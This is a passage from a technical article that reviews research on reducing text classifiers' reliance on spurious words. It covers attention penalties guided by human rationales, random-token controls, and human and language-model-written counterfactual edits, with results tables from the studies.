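*XMD* (Lee, Kadakia and colleagues, 2023) turned explanation regularisation into a tool for debugging classifiers. The tool displays the words that influenced a prediction, and the user clicks on a word to raise or lower its importance, either in one text or in every text that contains it. For example, rejecting "spielberg" everywhere would set its target importance to 0 throughout the training data. The tool then retrains the model with a penalty on its gradient-based attributions.

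Lee and colleagues report out-of-domain gains of up to 18%, but the largest gain in their accuracy tables is 12.5 points. That gain, from 82.0% to 94.5%, was for a model trained on the short film-review excerpts in SST and tested on full-length film reviews. The best version raised accuracy from 89.0% to 94.4% on Yelp and from 89.1% to 92.3% on Amazon.

The researchers simulated the feedback with existing rationales for SST, so these figures don't show what users of the tool would achieve. Only two graduate students tried the marking itself, and they took about 60 seconds per text with the tool, compared with 110 seconds when marking words from scratch.

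An experiment on hate speech came closer to repairing a list of flagged words. The researchers penalised any attribution to the names of groups, such as "muslims", which a classifier should not treat as evidence of hate. They tested six versions of the penalty on three new datasets each. Accuracy rose in ten of the 18 comparisons and fell in eight, with changes ranging from −5.2 to +3.4 points. Penalising a list of words that people would reasonably reject did not reliably improve the model.

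### Steering attention to random words

None of these results shows that it matters which words the annotators marked. A penalty also makes training harder, and that alone can improve a model that would otherwise memorise its training data. In *BERT, are you paying attention?*, Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested whether the choice of words matters by using random tokens (words or parts of words) as a control. For each training text, they randomly picked as many tokens as annotators had marked, using unmarked ones where possible. They trained some models to attend to the marked tokens and others to attend to the random ones.

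They used BERT and DeBERTa, a newer model of the same kind, on four datasets. Two contained film reviews (Zaidan and colleagues' IMDb reviews and SST). The other two were for detecting hate speech and for deciding whether a text is for or against something. The training sets ranged from 100 texts to the whole dataset, and they averaged the results over three runs.

The penalty also had to be large enough to affect training. The IMDb reviews averaged 489 tokens, so each token received very little attention, and the mean squared error for an untrained BERT was only about 0.0000008, compared with a classification loss of about 0.69 for a model that guesses between two labels. With λ = 1, as in several earlier studies, that penalty would have had almost no effect. Herrewijnen and colleagues therefore rescaled the penalties to match the classification loss at the start of training, then searched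 for the best λ for each penalty, dataset and training size.

The table shows BERT's F1 after training on IMDb reviews, averaged over the five penalties that they tried with both human and random marks.

| Training reviews | IMDb: no penalty | IMDb: human marks | IMDb: random tokens | Yelp: no penalty | Yelp: human marks | Yelp: random tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
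| 200 | 0.48 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| 500 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| 1,472 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.79 |

With 500 training reviews, human marks raised F1 on Yelp by 0.23 and random tokens raised it by 0.21, so the gain from human marks is not strong support for collecting rationales. With the full training set, neither made much difference.

The human marks may have had a small advantage on IMDb, where they did better than random tokens in 14 of the 20 combinations of penalty and training size and tied in one. On Yelp they did better in 11 and tied in one, about what chance would produce. The small-data results are also noisy. Without a penalty, BERT did worse with 200 reviews than with 100, and with 500 reviews its F1 on IMDb had a standard deviation of 0.16 across runs.

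Herrewijnen and colleagues think the penalty works mostly by adding noise. To check this, they shuffled the labels of the training texts, so that a model could reduce its classification loss only by memorising individual texts. Without a penalty, BERT began memorising after about 100 training steps and DeBERTa after about 70. With a penalty, neither model settled on a solution, and the losses looked similar for human and random marks. A penalty that spread attention evenly over the whole text performed about as well as no penalty, so merely adding a second term to the loss isn't enough.

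*A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2020) had already found a similar result in models that answer questions about images. Training them to focus on the parts of a picture that people considered relevant raised accuracy from 40.1% to between 48% and 49% on a test where the usual answers to each type of question differed from those in the training data. Training them to focus on random parts worked equally well.

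The earlier text studies had no such control, so it's unclear how much of their gains came from the choice of words.

### Where human marks beat random words

Herrewijnen and colleagues also planted a spurious correlation, and in that experiment the choice of words did matter. They took 500 IMDb reviews and altered the punctuation in 25%, 50% or 75% of them. They changed every full stop and question mark to an exclamation mark in the altered positive reviews, and every full stop and exclamation mark to a question mark in the altered negative ones. A model could then classify the altered reviews perfectly from punctuation alone.

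The researchers tested the models on unaltered reviews and on reviews with the punctuation reversed, so that positive reviews were full of question marks and negative ones full of exclamation marks. These are BERT's F1 scores with the mean-squared-error penalty:

| Training reviews altered | Penalty | Unaltered reviews | Reversed punctuation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | None | 0.89 | 0.07 |
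| | Human marks | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| | Random tokens | 0.86 | 0.09 |
| 50% | None | 0.83 | 0.00 |
| | Human marks | 0.86 | 0.07 |
| | Random tokens | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| 75% | None | 0.55 | 0.00 |
| | Human marks | 0.83 | 0.01 |
| | Random tokens | 0.57 | 0.00 |

When three quarters of the training reviews had misleading punctuation, human marks raised F1 on unaltered reviews from 0.55 to 0.83, while random tokens barely helped. This penalty gave the best result, but the other four showed the same pattern. Averaged over all five penalties, F1 was 0.77 with human marks and 0.60 with random tokens.

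The random tokens never included exclamation marks or question marks, so both versions steered attention away from the planted punctuation. The advantage of the human marks must therefore come from which words the annotators marked.

This helps explain why random tokens could do as well as human marks on ordinary reviews but not here. In ordinary reviews, opinion words are the best guide to the label, so the model already learns to use them. The main danger with a few hundred reviews is memorisation, which any kind of noise discourages. When 75% of the reviews have telltale punctuation, only 125 of the 500 force the model to learn from words. An F1 of 0.55 is in fact close to what BERT achieved with 100 ordinary reviews. Noise doesn't help much because the punctuation is easy to learn. Human marks also identify the opinion words in the other 375 reviews, which the labels no longer do.

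But the penalty didn't stop BERT from using the punctuation. When 75% of the reviews were altered and BERT was trained with human marks, its F1 on reviews with reversed punctuation was 0.01, so it got almost every one wrong. It had learned to use the words when the punctuation was uninformative, but it still followed the punctuation when the two conflicted. Similarly, a model might get better at classifying reviews that don't mention Spielberg and still misjudge every unfavourable review that does.

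Larger values of λ helped somewhat on the reversed reviews, but only with human marks. DeBERTa was less easily misled in the first place. When 75% of the reviews were altered and the penalty used absolute differences, its F1 on reversed punctuation was 0.05 without marks, 0.20 with random tokens and 0.37 with human marks. The result with human marks varied a lot between runs (standard deviation 0.24).

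### How a model can meet the penalty and still use the name

The attributions barely reflect these improvements. Herrewijnen and colleagues measured how well the model's attention matched the marks using AUC, here the probability that a marked token ranks above an unmarked one. In the experiment with 75% altered reviews, training with human marks raised the AUC from 0.49 to 0.69. When they repeated the measurement with SHAP, which was not used in training, the AUC rose only from 0.54 to 0.55. Either the model's reliance on the marked words hardly changed, or SHAP could not detect the change.

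Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, studied this gap in more detail. They trained a language model on SST with a penalty on the attention in its last layer, then examined it with other attribution methods. The AUC for last-layer attention rose from 35.6% to 78.6%. For DecompX, a method that traces each word's contribution through the whole network, the AUC went from 58.5% to 58.4%. Attention in most earlier layers also barely changed.

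A transformer can produce this result because each layer mixes information between words. By the last layer, the position that started as "boring" may also carry information about "Spielberg". Suppose "boring" contributes −1.5 to the score for a positive label and "Spielberg" contributes +1.8, as in the made-up classifier from the first section. An early layer adds the +1.8 to the position of "boring", so that position now carries −1.5 + 1.8 = 0.3. The last layer attends only to that position.

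| | Attention to "boring" in the last layer | Mismatch | Score | p(positive) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A boring film from Spielberg | 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.57 |
| The same review without "Spielberg" | 1 | 0 | −1.5 | 0.18 |

The attention matches the annotators' marks perfectly, but removing the name still changes the prediction. This can happen without being a goal of training, because it is easier to reduce the penalty by changing the last layer's attention than by changing what the rest of the network computes, especially when the name also helps predict the training labels.

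Checking the repair with the attribution method used in training will therefore give a misleadingly good result. A different attribution method is a better check, and an edit test on the director's name is better still.

### Does greater reliance on marked words cause the gains?

Ferreira and colleagues also tried penalties that are harder to satisfy in this way. One used attention rollout, which combines attention from all layers to estimate how much of each original word reaches the output. When they simply added this penalty to the classification loss, as usual, it had almost no effect on the attributions, because they chose the settings that classified best, and these left most of the mismatch in place. So they instead trained the model to minimise the classification loss under a strict limit that kept the mismatch close to the lowest value it could reach.

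The table compares results averaged over 15 runs. The first two columns show how well the attributions matched the marks on SST, and the others show F1.

| Training | AUC, last-layer attention | AUC, DecompX | SST | Full-length film reviews | Yelp | Amazon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No penalty | 35.6 | 58.5 | 94.4 | 91.0 | 94.4 | 83.9 |
| Penalty on last-layer attention | 78.6 | 58.4 | 94.3 | 93.1 | 95.1 | 84.1 |
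| Strict limit with attention rollout | 63.2 | 76.9 | 91.1 | 89.6 | 92.4 | 81.4 |

The ordinary penalty improved the out-of-domain results without a clear increase in reliance on the marked words. The strict limit increased that reliance, but the results got worse on every dataset. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that greater reliance on the words people mark doesn't seem to cause the out-of-domain gains. Comparing individual runs supports this, since models whose attributions matched the marks better did not tend to do better on new reviews.

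The gains came partly from having fewer bad runs, as they may have in the experiments with BERT on Amazon reviews. On the full-length film reviews, the ordinary penalty reduced the standard deviation between runs from 4.4 to 2.4 points. This variation between runs also casts doubt on XMD's largest gain, which was 12.5 points. XMD's unregularised model scored 82.0%, while the 15 models without a penalty averaged 91.0 on the same kind of test. The two studies used similar language models, though one measured F1 and the other accuracy. If XMD's unregularised model came from an unusually bad run, much of the gain may have come from replacing it with a typical one.

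The strict limit may have failed because of the target it used, so its failure doesn't show that relying on the right words is useless. SST's rationales cover almost half the words in a text, and the target gave every marked word equal weight. A model that followed it closely would have to treat "masterpiece" as no more important than any other word in the same marked phrase, though people who mark both words don't mean that they matter equally.

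The test data also contained no planted spurious correlation. If a model already relies mainly on reasonable words, forcing it to match the annotators' marks more closely corrects little and can do harm. In the punctuation experiment, by contrast, the model had learned something plainly wrong, and the choice of words made a large difference. Both studies show that a gain on new reviews isn't evidence that a model has stopped using a spurious word.

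Ferreira and colleagues suggest learning which layers and attention heads to regularise, or letting the model select which rationales to learn from. A developer who wants to stop the model relying on a few flagged words could penalise only those words, as XMD allows, without constraining how the model weighs the rest. The mixed results with group names show that this approach can also fail.

### When rationales are worth collecting

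The benefit also depends on the task and the model. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (November 2025) tested an attention penalty on four language models and 14 versions of six datasets. The penalty raised the average F1 in 27 of the 56 combinations. BERT's gains were usually consistent across the three runs, but none were for GPT-Neo, which processes text only from left to right.

The most promising result came from recognising whether a sentence contains an argument. On this task, the penalty raised BERT's F1 by 14% when the test sentences covered new topics, but by only 1% when they covered the same topics as the training data. This fits the idea that rationales make a model rely less on words tied to particular topics, but the other three models showed no such gain on new topics. The study also lacked a control with random words, so noise could explain part of BERT's improvement.

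One might expect marks to help most when the marked words are informative by themselves. The researchers measured this with a score called sufficiency, which is unrelated to the probability of sufficiency in the first section:

sufficiency = p(correct label | whole text) − p(correct label | marked words only)

A score near zero means the marked words alone are enough for the model to make its prediction. For "A boring film from Spielberg", the made-up classifier gives the correct, negative label a probability of 0.43. With only "boring" as input, the probability is 0.82. The sufficiency is 0.43 − 0.82 = −0.39, so the rest of the sentence makes the prediction worse.

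Low scores did not reliably predict which datasets would benefit from the penalty. For individual texts, the result was nearly the opposite of what the researchers had expected, because models were more often right about the texts with the highest scores. The formula partly explains this. In a task with two labels, a score above 0.5 is possible only if the model gives the correct label a probability above 0.5 on the whole text, and so classifies the text correctly. Likewise, a score below −0.5 is possible only if the model misclassifies the whole text.

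In the tasks where the penalty worked best, it improved predictions mainly for texts with high scores, where the model had been using words outside the rationale. ModernBERT, a more recent version of BERT, was the only exception. The researchers suggest two reasons why the marks sometimes don't help: the model may already use the marked words, or the penalty may remove a shortcut that had been improving its performance on familiar data. A developer would want to remove a shortcut such as a director's name, even though the repair would look like a failure when judged by ordinary test accuracy.

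Since neither the task nor the sufficiency score reliably predicts whether human marks will help, a developer could start by having annotators mark words in a few hundred reviews. The developer could then train three sets of models on those reviews, one with the human marks, one with random words in their place, and one with no penalty, using several runs of each. If the models trained with human marks don't do better than those trained with random words on reviews from a new source or in an edit test on directors' names, paying annotators to mark thousands more reviews is probably not worthwhile.

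## Building new training examples from the marked words

A penalty on attributions leaves the training reviews unchanged, so a director's name still predicts their labels just as well. Researchers have also used annotators' judgement to create new training reviews that weaken this correlation. They can change words that are irrelevant to the label and keep the label, or change the words that determine the label and reverse it.

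### Changing the words nobody marked

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *A Rationale-Centric Framework for Human-in-the-loop Machine Learning*, developed a method for training on only 50 or 100 labelled reviews:

1. Annotators mark phrases of up to three words that justify the label. They mark all of "not great" instead of just "not", and they skip ratings such as "5 stars" because other sources may use other scales.
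2. A language model replaces a random 5% of the unmarked words with others that fit the context. The new review keeps the old label.
3. The researchers train a classifier on the old and new reviews, then use an attribution method based on removing phrases to find the ones it relies on.
4. People check those phrases. If the classifier relies on a phrase that doesn't support the label (a false rationale), the program replaces it. If the classifier ignores a phrase that does (a missed rationale), the sentence containing it becomes a new example.
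5. The researchers retrain the classifier with the added examples.

Take the made-up positive review "Spielberg's new film is enjoyable. I loved it", in which annotators have marked "enjoyable" and "loved":

| Step | New example, also labelled positive |
| --- | --- |
| Replace an unmarked word | Spielberg's latest film is enjoyable. I loved it. |
| Correct a false rationale, "Spielberg" | Cameron's new film is enjoyable. I loved it. |
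| Correct a missed rationale, "loved" | I loved it. |

In one real case, the classifier relied on the film title "Soylent Green", and the program produced favourable reviews of "Gang Orange" and "Village Spring".

Copies of favourable reviews with the name replaced teach a classifier that a review can be favourable without the name, but they add no unfavourable reviews that contain it. If nine of the ten reviews that mention Spielberg are favourable, the reviews that still mention him afterwards will also be mostly favourable. The replacements can also become spurious words. If "Cameron" appears only in copies of favourable reviews, it perfectly predicts a positive label.

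### How much the marks added

Lu and colleagues trained RoBERTa on IMDb reviews and averaged its accuracy over ten runs. The last row of the table uses reviews that crowd workers rewrote for an earlier study, described below.

| Training data | IMDb | Tweets | SST-2 | Yelp | Amazon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 reviews | 88.6% | 77.3% | 79.3% | 91.5% | 89.6% |
| 50, plus 350 copies with any words replaced | 89.7% | 79.2% | 78.9% | 91.9% | 89.7% |
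| 50, plus 350 copies with unmarked words replaced | 90.2% | 80.5% | 81.3% | 93.0% | 90.1% |
| 100 reviews | 88.6% | 78.6% | 80.5% | 92.5% | 89.8% |
| 100, plus 700 corrections of false and missed rationales | 90.8% | 80.3% | 82.4% | 93.2% | 90.5% |
| 1,707 reviews | 93.2% | 71.2% | 80.2% | 93.7% | 90.3% |
| 1,707, plus 1,707 rewritten by people | 92.7% | 70.0% | 80.3% | 91.9% | 90.5% |

The second row shows what copying achieves without the marks. Protecting the marked words added between 0.4 and 2.4 points to that. All five differences favour the marks, but each is small enough to be chance, given the variation between runs. A large difference would have been surprising, because annotators marked about six phrases per review and replacing 5% of all the words would often miss every one of them.

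The corrections raised accuracy by 0.7 to 2.2 points over training on the same 100 reviews alone. Lu and colleagues didn't test 100 reviews with only the random replacements, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from people checking the classifier. They also found that marked phrases accounted for 57% of the corrected classifier's sensitivity to words, compared with 43% for the classifier trained on 50 reviews. But they measured this with the same attribution method that had selected the phrases to correct.

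Adding copies helped at first, but increasing the number from 350 to 1,150 lowered accuracy on four of the five test sets and raised it by less than 0.1 points on the other. Lu and colleagues suspect that the copies introduced new spurious patterns.

Lu and colleagues sent back 10.6% of the negative reviews and 7.6% of the positive ones because they were marked incorrectly. Marking a review took 184 seconds on average and rewriting one takes about 300, so marking is about 1.6 times as fast. Lu and colleagues call their method 27.88 times as efficient as rewriting because they compare marking 100 reviews with rewriting 1,707, and they didn't test what rewriting 100 reviews would achieve.

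### Rewriting a review to reverse its sentiment

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) collected the rewritten reviews for *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*. They asked Mechanical Turk workers to revise a review so that the opposite label applied, keep it coherent and make no unnecessary changes. For example, one worker turned a complaint about a scene in a sports film into praise by changing "worst" to "wildest" and the rating from 3 stars to 8.

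Two workers rewrote each of 2,500 reviews, for $0.65 per rewrite. The researchers rejected about 2% of the rewrites and kept one version of each review. Lu and colleagues give the cost as over $10,000, but that total also covers a larger set of sentence pairs for natural language inference. At $0.65 each, the review rewrites would have cost about $3,250.

This method weakens spurious words without anyone having to identify them. A linear classifier trained on the original reviews treated "will" as a sign of praise and "script" as a sign of criticism. Workers had no reason to change either word, so each usually stayed in the review while the label reversed. Suppose that 100 reviews contain "script", 70 of them negative:

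| | Negative | Positive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original reviews | 70 | 30 |
| Rewritten reviews | 30 | 70 |
| Combined | 100 | 100 |

In the combined data, "script" no longer predicts the label, and neither would "spielberg", even if 90 of the 100 original reviews mentioning him were favourable.

The next table compares classifiers trained on equal numbers of reviews, either all original or half original and half rewritten.

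| Classifier | Training reviews | IMDb | Rewritten IMDb | Amazon | Tweets | Yelp |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear (SVM) | 3,400 original | 85.1% | 54.3% | 74.7% | 61.2% | 81.8% |
| | Half rewritten | 83.7% | 87.3% | 77.1% | 66.5% | 87.6% |
| BERT | 3,400 original | 90.2% | 86.1% | 80.0% | 79.3% | 85.3% |
| | Half rewritten | 88.5% | 95.1% | 85.1% | 82.9% | 89.4% |

Training on the rewritten reviews lowered scores on ordinary IMDb reviews by less than two points and raised them by 2.4 to 5.8 points on the three new sources. The rewritten test reviews directly check whether a classifier relies on spurious words, because any word the workers left alone now appears with the opposite label. The linear classifier trained on the original reviews did little better than guessing on the rewritten ones.

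Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals*, tried a version that needs less human work, in which a program swaps genuine words for their antonyms. Their linear classifier had learned to associate "free" with negative Kindle reviews. The program turns "This was a free book that sounded boring to me" into a positive example by changing "boring" to "interesting", so "free" appears once with each label. With about 50 genuine words supplied by people, the classifier was about as accurate as one trained with 1,700 human rewrites.

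### Adding noise to marked and unmarked words

If workers changed the right words, those words should help a classifier on reviews from any source, while the rest should help mainly on IMDb. Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Explaining the Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* by replacing words in the 1,707 original training reviews with random ones, treating the words that workers had edited as marked. The test sets were half positive and half negative, so guessing would score 50%.

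| Words replaced with noise | Linear: IMDb | Linear: Yelp | BERT: IMDb | BERT: Yelp |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 87.8% | 79.9% | 87.4% | 83.7% |
| All marked words | 76.7% | 51.5% | 69.0% | 52.3% |
| All unmarked words | 78.0% | 81.4% | 71.3% | 70.1% |

Without the marked words, the linear classifier still got 76.7% of IMDb reviews right but barely beat chance on Yelp. So the unmarked words helped a lot in predicting IMDb labels but were useless for reviews of restaurants and other businesses. Removing the unmarked words instead made the classifier slightly better on Yelp. This is good evidence that, as a group, the words people changed were the ones that matter across sources.

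When an attention model chose the words, adding noise to them lowered the linear classifier's accuracy by about four points on both IMDb and Yelp.

BERT fits the prediction less well. Replacing all the unmarked words lowered its Yelp score by 13.6 points, perhaps because it needs coherent sentences. With only 30% of them replaced, it scored 85.1%, slightly higher than without noise.

The experiment can't show that every mark was right, or that annotators found every genuine word. Kaushik and colleagues call the test speculative and note that a spurious word may still predict the label in data from a related source. For example, a correlation learned from book reviews may also hold for audiobook reviews.

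### Genuine words that annotators leave alone

Workers who rewrote the same review often changed different parts of it. The positions they edited had an average Jaccard overlap of 25.5%, which fell to 16.2% for the longest reviews. Each worker found one way to reverse the sentiment, which didn't necessarily require changing every word that expressed it.

Suppose a worker turns "A boring film with wooden acting" into "An enjoyable film with wooden acting". The new review is positive overall, but "wooden" now appears once with each label, like "spielberg", so the classifier can't distinguish the genuine word "wooden" from the spurious word "spielberg". Lu and colleagues' method has a similar weakness. If annotators forget to mark "wooden", the program may change it to "superb" and keep the negative label.

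Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, calculated when such omissions make training on the edits give a larger error than not using them. In their simplified linear model, where genuine and spurious features are equally strong overall, this happens when the edited features supply less than (1 + √13)/6, or about 77%, of the genuine features' total strength.

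They found the same problem in natural language inference. A RoBERTa model trained on examples that workers had edited only by inserting words scored 79.3% on other insertions, compared with 74.9% for a model trained on unedited data. But on edits that involved negation, the model trained on insertions scored 55.0%, compared with 69.3% for the model trained on unedited data.

Edits can also strengthen a spurious correlation. Workers often created contradictions by adding words like "not", which were already correlated with that label in the original data. On sentence pairs that contain a negation but no contradiction, accuracy fell from 63.3% to 55.7%. Ratings in film reviews could cause a similar problem, because workers who reverse the sentiment also change "3 stars" to "8 stars", and the rating still predicts the label.

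The benefit shrank as models improved. On inference data from a new source, training on edits changed BERT's accuracy from 59.7% to 60.2% and RoBERTa's from 73.8% to 70.0%. In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) also found that training on edits had no advantage over training on a similar amount of ordinary data. Inference may be a harder case than sentiment, as it was for training with rationales.

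### Retests with newer models

The sentiment results have only partly held up. In *SALAD*, Bae, Kim and colleagues (2025) repeated the IMDb experiment with RoBERTa-large, a bigger model than the original study used. They also tried an old technique that needs no annotators and randomly inserts, deletes, swaps or replaces words with synonyms.

| Training data | IMDb | Rewritten IMDb | Yelp | Food reviews | SST-2 | Tweets |
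| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original reviews | 94.1% | 92.3% | 94.9% | 95.2% | 79.4% | 73.0% |
| Original and human rewrites | 93.2% | 95.5% | 92.2% | 94.3% | 88.7% | 80.7% |
| Original and random edits | 93.6% | 93.7% | 95.3% | 95.4% | 89.7% | 81.2% |

Human rewrites helped considerably on SST-2 and tweets but hurt on Yelp and food reviews, and random edits did better on all four. Similarly, steering attention to random words helped about as much as steering it to marked ones. Human rewrites did better than random edits only on the rewritten test reviews, where spurious words suggest the wrong label. This test is the most relevant to a spurious word such as a director's name, but the test rewrites came from the same project as the training data.

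The gain on new sources also varies. In Lu and colleagues' experiment with a smaller RoBERTa, adding the same human rewrites made almost no difference on SST-2 and lowered accuracy on a different set of tweets.

### When a language model writes the edits

Language models have made rewriting much cheaper. Bae and colleagues had an OpenAI model reverse the sentiment of the reviews, then compared its rewrites with human ones as training data. Average accuracy on the four new sources was 89.6% with the model's rewrites and 88.9% with the human ones, but on the two IMDb tests the human rewrites did better, with 94.3% against 92.4%.

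One of their examples shows how a fluent rewrite can go wrong:

| Version | Opening words of the review |
| --- | --- |
| Original | "Long, boring, blasphemous." |
| Human | "Long, fascinating, soulful." |
| Language model | "Short, exciting, delightful." |

The person kept "long", so it appears with both labels. The language model changed it to "short", which leaves "long" as a sign of a bad review and makes "short" a sign of a good one.

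Other rewrites don't reverse the label. *People Make Better Edits* (Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues, 2023) found that this was a main reason automatic edits were less useful than human ones for detecting sexism and hate speech, although ChatGPT's came close. *iFlip* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026) reduced such failures by sending unsuccessful edits back to the language model with feedback. On IMDb, single attempts with a simple prompt changed a BERT classifier's prediction 59% to 92% of the time, depending on the language model, while repeated attempts did so at least 96% of the time. The paper reports that training on these edits improved accuracy on both original and human-rewritten reviews.

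However, a classifier's prediction can change even when the sentiment doesn't. If the classifier relies on "spielberg", replacing the name may change its prediction while the opinion stays the same. Using that edit as a training example with the opposite label would reinforce the classifier's reliance on the name.

Other recent results also depend on the quality of the edits. *Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) studies classifiers that judge opinions about particular aspects of a product or service. Edits that passed validation raised accuracy on reversed examples from 62.8% to 74.6%, while edits from a prompt alone raised it to 68.7%. On ordinary test data, the gains were 1.2 and 0.4 points, respectively. In *Macro* (2026), a study of multilingual text classification, directly prompted edits lowered accuracy on both datasets. *Parallel Universes,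 Parallel Languages* (2026) reports that model-written edits generally improved results on human-written edits in one task but worsened them in English natural language inference.

People may not need to check every edit. In *Improving Classifier Robustness through Active Generation of Pairwise Counterfactuals* (2023), human labels for 10% of the generated examples were enough to train a second classifier to label the rest, with gains on SST-2 comparable to those from labelling them all by hand. A developer with a list of flagged words could add an automatic check, for example by asking the language model to reverse the opinion but keep "Spielberg", then discarding any rewrite that drops the name.
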